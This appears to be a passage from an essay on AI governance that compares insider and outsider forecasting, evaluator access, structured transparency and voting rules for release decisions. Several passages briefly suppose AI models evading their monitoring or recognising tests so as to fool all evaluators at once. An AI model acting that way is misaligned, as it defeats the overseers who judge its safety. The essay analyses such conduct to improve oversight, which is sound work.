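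Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin found in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that the evidence for this claim was much weaker than it sounded. The evidence came from a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the two groups on questions both had answered. The analysts had traded in an internal prediction market, where people buy and sell bets on events and the price serves as the group's forecast. The tournament team's winning figure came from a different method, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 per cent. When amateurs in the tournament used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts. A better method of combining forecasts may therefore explain most of the 30 per cent.

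Even after this correction, the analysts' access to secrets gave them no clear advantage. But many of the questions concerned public events, such as whether a leader would lose office. Newspapers report much of the relevant evidence about such events, but they can't report how an unreleased AI model performs. Intelligence analysts can also be good forecasters. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found that they distinguished very well between what would happen and what wouldn't, and that they erred mainly by being too cautious.

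### The Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no significant stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

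The agencies had seen far more evidence than the public, but they interpreted it with a strong presumption that Iraq was hiding something. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to repeat the mistake. Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons depended on one defector, known as Curveball, whom American analysts had not been able to question. Some intelligence officers doubted his story, but their doubts did not reach everyone who relied on it. Secrecy within the agencies made it harder to discover that many judgments that seemed separate relied on one source.

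Some insiders were right about parts of the case. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear programme at all. The estimate recorded these dissents without adopting them.

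People without access did no better as a group. Before the war, most Americans also believed that Iraq had such weapons, partly because their government told them so. The best new evidence came from United Nations inspectors, who returned to Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency was reporting that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Their separate source of information was more useful than a second reading of the analysts' files would have been.

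### Bias against missing information

A numerical example shows when people with less information can judge better. If someone's estimates are wrong by a constant amount on average (the bias) and also vary at random around that average, the expected squared error is

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose insiders' estimates have a bias of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. Their expected squared error is 20² + 5², or 425. Outsiders know less, so their estimates have a standard deviation of 15, but their bias is only 5. Their expected squared error is 5² + 15², or 250, so they judge better than the insiders. Insiders would judge better if their bias were below 15.

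Showing the insiders' evidence to an outsider could combine the outsider's small bias with the insiders' small spread. With a bias of 5 and a spread of 5, the error falls to 50. Averaging the estimates of nine outsiders who had not seen the evidence would also give 50, but only if their random errors were independent, so that averaging divided their variance by nine. Averaging one insider's estimate with one outsider's, when their random errors are unrelated, gives an error of about 219 if their biases point the same way and about 119 if they point in opposite directions.

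The example assumes that missing information makes outsiders' estimates more scattered but not more biased. Secrecy about AI can also bias them. If companies release models late and publish mainly reassuring results, everyone who relies on public evidence will tend to underestimate both the pace of progress and its dangers. If this gives the outsiders a bias of 20, their error rises to 625, which is higher than the insiders'. The public's forecasts of AI progress have been too low on average, but secrecy is unlikely to be the main cause, because the forecasters could have done better with public trends alone.

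### Evaluators with employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise within hours. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. In terms of the example, this lets less biased people see the evidence.

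The arrangement loses most of the benefits of involving many people. Six people can't supply many different ways of thinking, and evaluators who work beside a company's staff for long enough may come to share its assumptions. A bias that grew from 5 to 15 would cancel everything the evaluators had gained from access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team repeated the work without knowing the first team's conclusion, readers could see whether the result depended on who did it. Anthropic already works with other evaluators and could ask one of them to do this.

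More access has not meant more published evidence. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR said of its spring assessment of four developers that, apart from cases it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The heavy cuts came when METR had the deepest access and had seen far more that was worth hiding. A company's right to redact may therefore matter most in the reviews from which the public could learn the most.

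*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) objects that evaluators can't reassure a rival company or government when the laboratories engage them and set the thresholds they judge by. This objection is more about trust than accuracy, but it affects accuracy too, because a correct finding won't change the judgments of people who don't believe it.

Every organisation that holds secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

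### Lay members with clearance

An organiser could instead give a small group of ordinary citizens security clearance and let them read the evidence alongside specialists. In American criminal trials involving classified information, jurors can see secret evidence without clearance, though lawyers and court staff generally need it. Nobody seems to have tried either arrangement with a randomly selected panel on AI risk. Byrne's request comes closest, since the committee's members are elected politicians and not AI specialists.

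The usual checks for security clearance can exclude people with large debts or close ties abroad, so a cleared panel would be less varied than the population it came from. Its members could not discuss the evidence with a friend who knew the subject, or fully explain their verdict to outsiders. They would bring fresh assumptions to the material, but most would need a specialist's help to understand it. If the only cleared specialists worked for the developer, the panel would pick up the developer's bias.

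The risk of a leak also limits the group's size. If each person with access has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of leaking something, deliberately or through theft, the chance of at least one leak a year is about 3 per cent with six people and 53 per cent with 150. That risk might be tolerable for figures on research speed, which lose their value as rivals catch up, but not for instructions for making a pathogen. A panel would rarely need such instructions, because to judge the danger it mostly needs to know how often the model got them right and who checked.

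People who are allowed to read secret evidence may not read it. Members of Congress could read the classified Iraq estimate before they voted on the war, but the *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its summary.

### Published summaries

A summary can reach everyone, including people with unexpected objections whom no organiser would have thought to give security clearance. But whoever writes it decides what readers can question. The version of the Iraq estimate that the CIA published in October 2002 left out many of the classified version's qualifications and gave little idea of how far the agencies disagreed. Anthropic's public statement about research speed similarly left out a qualification, though on a far smaller scale.

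News coverage shortens a summary further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, where success is easy to grade, and progress on open-ended work could be slower.

METR reduced these losses by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see which conclusions rest on hidden material and give them less weight. An evaluator could go further and state how confident it is with all the evidence and how confident it would be with only the public evidence. Readers could then see from the difference how much they are taking on trust. But they could also see whether the hidden evidence raised or lowered the evaluator's confidence, which a company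 might also want to keep secret.

### Answering set questions about hidden data

Computer scientists have developed ways for people to learn a particular fact from data without seeing the data. Andrew Trask and colleagues grouped these methods under the name "structured transparency" in 2020. In a simple version, a developer loads its incident records into a sealed system, and the developer and the people asking agree on a program that counts the incidents in which a model evaded its monitoring. The system runs the program and releases only the count. A citizens' assembly could ask questions this way without its members needing security clearances.

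Answers that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose the system releases only average test scores. If the average for a company's eight internal models is 61, and the average for the seven oldest is 58, anyone can work out that the newest scored 82. Designers can prevent this by adding random noise, which makes the answers less exact, or by limiting the number of questions people can ask.

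The system also doesn't show whether the developer loaded all of its records, so an inspector with access would still have to check that separately. People must also know what to ask. An assembly could have asked how many of Anthropic's automated filters were working and received a correct answer without learning of the gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, because that gap lay in something the filters never covered. Set questions are useful for checking a specific claim, such as whether research has sped up by a factor of two. They are of little use for finding a problem nobody has thought of, which a person reading through the records would be more likely to notice.

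## Decision rules and the division of tasks

Adding people can make a decision more accurate or much less accurate, depending on what each of them has the power to do. Someone who finds a hidden problem in a developer's records might be able to stop a release alone, or might have only one vote among many. Condorcet's theorem covers majority decisions, but many decisions about AI are not made by majority vote. One company can release a model that all its rivals consider too dangerous, and one country can wreck an agreement that all the others want.

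### Five judges and two kinds of mistake

Suppose five judges examine an AI system that is in fact dangerous. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly calling it safe, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can release it, the chance that it is released is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Under majority rule, at least three judges have to make that mistake, and the chance falls to 0.9 per cent. If all five must agree to release it, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent.

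Now suppose the system is safe, and each judge has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly calling it dangerous. If all five must agree to a release, at least one judge will wrongly block it 41 per cent of the time. The table gives the rates of both kinds of mistake for every possible rule.

| Votes needed for release | Dangerous system released | Safe system blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
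| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With 21 such judges, both 41 per cent figures rise to 89 per cent, while a majority makes either mistake in fewer than two cases in a million. Widening the group improves decisions made by majority but worsens them where one person's opinion is enough to decide.

### How bad each mistake would be

A majority of these judges is as likely to release a dangerous system as to hold back a safe one, but these mistakes are rarely equally bad. Holding back a safe medical model for three months deprives some patients of better care, while releasing a model that helps someone start an epidemic could kill millions. Let *R* be how many times worse it is to release a dangerous system than to hold back a safe one.

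Each vote for "dangerous" from one of these judges multiplies the odds of danger by 9, and each vote for "safe" divides them by 9. If *k* of *n* judges vote "safe", then

odds of danger = prior odds × 9ⁿ⁻²ᵏ,

where the prior odds are the odds before anyone voted. Releasing the system is the better choice if these odds, multiplied by *R*, come to less than 1.

If one system in ten is dangerous, a simple majority of five is the best rule when *R* is between 1 and 81. Requiring four votes is best from 81 to 6,561, and requiring all five is best from there to about 531,000. Above that, even a unanimous vote leaves too much doubt to justify a release.

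Giving every judge a veto is therefore not always the careful choice. If holding back one safe system counts as a loss of 1 and *R* is 1,000, the average loss per system is 0.86 under majority rule, 0.12 if four judges must approve and 0.37 if all must. Unanimity does worse than requiring four votes because it blocks so many safe systems.

Developers already make this value judgment. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. Altman was explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict safeguards differs from Anthropic's, and his remark amounts to choosing a lower *R*. Austin replies that the vast majority of people would reject this trade-off. Austin cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause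 to allow time for safeguards. These figures do not fully support the claim, because they do not measure how much benefit people would give up to avoid a given harm.

### When judges share an error

These calculations all assume independent errors, but a dangerous system that recognises tests could fool all five judges at once. Suppose 5 per cent of dangerous systems do this, and each judge also makes enough independent errors to keep their total error rate at 10 per cent. If any one judge can release a system, the judges would release 28 per cent of dangerous systems instead of 41 per cent, because their mistakes coincide more often. Under majority rule they would release 5.1 per cent, and under unanimity 5.0 per cent.

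Giving every judge a veto then adds almost no protection beyond a majority vote, but it still blocks 41 per cent of safe systems if the judges' errors about safe systems remain independent. An organiser who wants a veto to add safety should give it to someone who tests the system in a different way.

### The unilateralist's curse

The problem in the table's first row has a name, which comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They considered *N* people who can each carry out some initiative alone and who all want to serve the common good. Each person's estimate of the initiative's value is its true value *V* plus a random, independent error. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one person goes ahead anyway is

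1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ,

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1. One person acting alone goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. With five people the chance that someone does is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent.

In the model, the most optimistic person decides, and the more people there are, the further the highest estimate tends to be above the truth. This happens even though nobody is selfish or biased. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

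In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. Giving more people access to secret evidence about AI carries a similar risk. Any new reader might steal the evidence or leak it by accident, but might also sincerely conclude that the public ought to see it.

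AI companies are in this position whenever several of them can build the same kind of system. Suppose five companies are each deciding whether to release a model with a dangerous hacking ability, and each relies on one judge who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. If each company instead follows the majority of five such judges, and all 25 err independently, the chance falls to 4.2 per cent. More participation inside companies would therefore reduce the risk considerably, even though each company could still act alone.

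Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, since one party's mistake can block a worthwhile action. For example, any one company can spoil an agreed slowdown by racing ahead. If a slowdown would be worthwhile but each of five companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly judging it harmful, it has a 41 per cent chance of failing. Adding more companies raises that chance.

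### Remedies for the curse

One remedy is to share evidence and reasoning among everyone who could act, before anyone does. This may be impossible if they do not know who the others are or if the evidence is dangerous to share. People may also still disagree afterwards, as the sceptics and worried experts did after eight weeks of discussing AI risk.

People can allow for the curse even without communicating. Each person asks what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has judged it a bad idea, because their own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, initiatives are worth zero on average, and their true values and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. With four people, raising the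 threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone carries out an initiative worth −1 from about 50 to 9 per cent. It also lowers the chance that someone carries out an initiative worth +1 from nearly 100 to 94 per cent. But real people can rarely put such numbers on a decision, and a company has to trust its rivals to be equally cautious.

The remaining remedy is to act as the group decides while keeping one's own opinion. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could jointly discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. People could also follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. In simulations with five people, a majority vote did nearly as well as someone who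 knew the initiative's true value would have. Following national laws can fail when an initiative's effects cross borders, because the country that judges it most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

Deciding who gets to vote is harder. People who thought an initiative unwise may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who could leaves out many of the doubters. Suppose 100 equally competent researchers are evenly split over whether to build an AI system, and 45 of the opponents leave the field. A vote among the rest comes out 50 to 5 in favour. Letting people outside the companies vote could correct this, so accuracy as well as fairness is a reason to include them. But outsiders select themselves too, and a vote among staff at organisations that campaign against AI would be skewed the other way.

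### Acting alone for good reasons

Deferring to the group would also have stopped some people whom many now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post by a critic, remarks that people often invoke the curse to try to stop someone else from doing something that might cause harm.

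Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may be more likely to remember lone actors who succeeded than those who failed. They add that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm overall, because past scholars may have deferred to authority so much that a push in the other direction was useful. Someone deciding today therefore has to judge whether people in their field act alone too readily or too rarely, which is difficult.

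An easier test is whether others can correct a mistake. A regulator can check a report of a flaw and dismiss it if it is wrong, but nobody can withdraw instructions for making a pathogen once they are online. So it makes sense to let anyone report a flaw, and to require wide agreement before anyone publishes such instructions.

A temporary stop falls in between. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) suggests using AI in group chats and shared documents, where several people can see its reasoning and anyone who spots a problem can start a pause. This right to pause is a temporary veto, so false alarms will become more common as the group grows. Its value depends on what people do during the pause.

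Suppose any of the five judges can start a pause, after which all five review the objection and take a majority vote. If the review cuts each judge's error rate from 10 to 2 per cent, and the new errors are independent of the old ones, a dangerous system is released about 0.009 per cent of the time. A safe system stays blocked only 0.003 per cent of the time, although 41 per cent of safe systems are delayed. If the review leaves each judge's error rate at 10 per cent, a dangerous system is released about 0.9 per cent of the time, about the same as with a single majority vote.

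### Dividing the work

In the formula for choosing a rule, the judges' error rates are matters of fact, while *R* depends on what people value. It seems natural to have specialists supply the facts and the public supply the values, and several proposals divide the tasks roughly this way.

Xiyue's scheme of August 2026 would give citizens' assemblies two of four tasks. They would say what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values, and they would later review whether institutions had acted within accepted norms. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate is a model for the first task, since its members turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, and officials would respond to emergencies within limits an assembly had set in advance. For example, an assembly could decide that officials may shut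 down a model for three days if two of three evaluators report that its developer has lost control of it.

The assembly's review still depends on the specialists' diagnosis. To judge whether officials were right to shut down a model, the assembly has to know what the model was doing, and if the specialists got that wrong, the assembly will probably repeat their mistake.

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a different division of tasks in September 2026. They want a global citizens' assembly, independent of both laboratories and governments, to set the pace of frontier AI, and independent evaluators to check whether each laboratory keeps to it. They compare the race between companies to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. All the hunters prefer the stag, but any who expect the others to leave will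 go after a hare instead.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing ahead is worth 3, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. A company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that all the others will. With four rivals who decide independently, it would need to be about 74 per cent confident that each one will slow down. Evaluators' reports could raise that confidence without changing what anyone values. The assembly's part is harder to do accurately, because the right pace depends partly on how much safer an extra six months would make AI. Its members would have to get that estimate from specialists, who disagree about it.

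In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement that would give scientists and the public a veto each over superintelligence. It called for a ban on development until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could happen safely and "strong public buy-in". The public's veto adds less to safety the more closely the public follows the scientists. Suppose scientists would wrongly agree that an unsafe system was safe 5 per cent of the time, and the public would wrongly support it 30 per cent of the time. If the two errors are independent, an unsafe system would pass both tests 1.5 per cent of the time. If the public supports whatever the scientists endorse, the figure stays at 5 per cent. The public's veto may also have another purpose, since people can reasonably refuse a safe technology that they do not want.

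Both conditions are also hard to measure. AI researchers and safety specialists disagree so much that the consensus could depend on who counts as a scientist. On public support, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, so a rule that required 60 per cent support for a slowdown could be met in one poll and missed in another. These polls also covered only one country.

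*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes dividing the work by subject rather than between facts and values. Randomly selected juries would handle safety review, economic change, rights and shared global resources, and another jury would resolve conflicts between them. The objections from expertise and secrecy both apply to the safety jury. Its members would need specialist help to understand the evidence, and they could not discuss anything secret because the proposal includes an open record of every hearing.

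### Values inside technical estimates

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot keep values out of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

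Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that such choices come up well before a scientist reaches a conclusion. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour risks exaggerating the danger of dioxin, while leaving it out risks missing that danger.

Evaluators who read records of AI agents at work face the same choice. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 records clearly show a model trying to evade monitoring, and another 60 might. The rate is 2 per cent if the evaluator counts only the clear cases and 8 per cent if the doubtful ones are included. If a citizens' assembly has set a limit of 5 per cent, whether the model passes depends on how the evaluator treats the doubtful cases.

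Definitions can contain value judgments too. LEAP's threshold for a major harm event is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which would exclude a million people wrongly losing small welfare payments, however accurate the panel's forecasts. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, goes further and argues that experts alone cannot be responsible for resolving the dilemmas AI raises, because these are "inherently political and societal". This is a convincing argument for involving citizens in choosing which harms to count, but it does not show that they would estimate those harms more accurately.

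Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave others to weigh the consequences. An evaluator could likewise publish both the 2 and the 8 per cent and explain the difference. Rudner had already objected that anyone who settles on a probability accepts a claim about what the probability is, so the same problem arises for that claim.

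Rudner's objection seems right in principle, but it matters only when the leftover choices would change the decision. An evaluator who has made ten yes-or-no choices can have a computer repeat the analysis for all 1,024 combinations, then tell the assembly only about the choices that push the result across the assembly's limit. METR did part of this when it varied the choices in its analysis of Anthropic's progress and published the range of results. This does not help with choices that nobody noticed making, so an organiser also needs evaluators with different values and training.

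### Facts inside value judgments

Citizens' judgments of how bad an error would be also depend on technical facts. Suppose an assembly decides that a dangerous release would be 1,000 times as bad as delaying a safe system, believing that such a release would kill about 100 people. With the five judges above, and one system in ten dangerous, this means requiring four votes. Specialists later conclude that the release would kill 10,000. If the assembly thinks 100 times as many deaths are 100 times as bad, *R* rises to 100,000 and the right rule becomes unanimity, even though the members' values have not changed.

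An assembly can avoid some of this by giving conditional answers. Its members might accept an extra one in 10,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack to get new medicines two years earlier, but not to get them two months earlier. Specialists could then apply the answer that fits the facts and call the assembly back if none does. The answers should probably compare concrete cases, since members of the public gave very different estimates of the chance of extinction depending on whether they answered in odds or percentages.

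Landemore's plan for a worldwide consultation asks, among other things, what AI should never be allowed to do. Answers to that question are unconditional, but people who say that an AI system should never act on a computer network without permission might change their minds if nothing else could react fast enough to stop an attack. The AI models that conduct the consultation could also distort the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's.

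Whoever labels a question "technical" or "political" can influence the outcome, so it may be better for the public and experts to work together on each step of a decision. Steingrüber and Baum split the choice of an AI system's norms into three steps: finding the reasons that matter, judging how strong each one is, and combining them. They suggest that in the first step the public could list reasons, and experts could add missing ones or veto some. The same could work for a list of concerns about a model, but the choice of decision rule would matter again. If any one of five experts can strike out a concern, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound one, the list loses 41 per cent of the public's sound concerns. If a majority of the experts must agree to strike one out, it loses 0.9 per cent.
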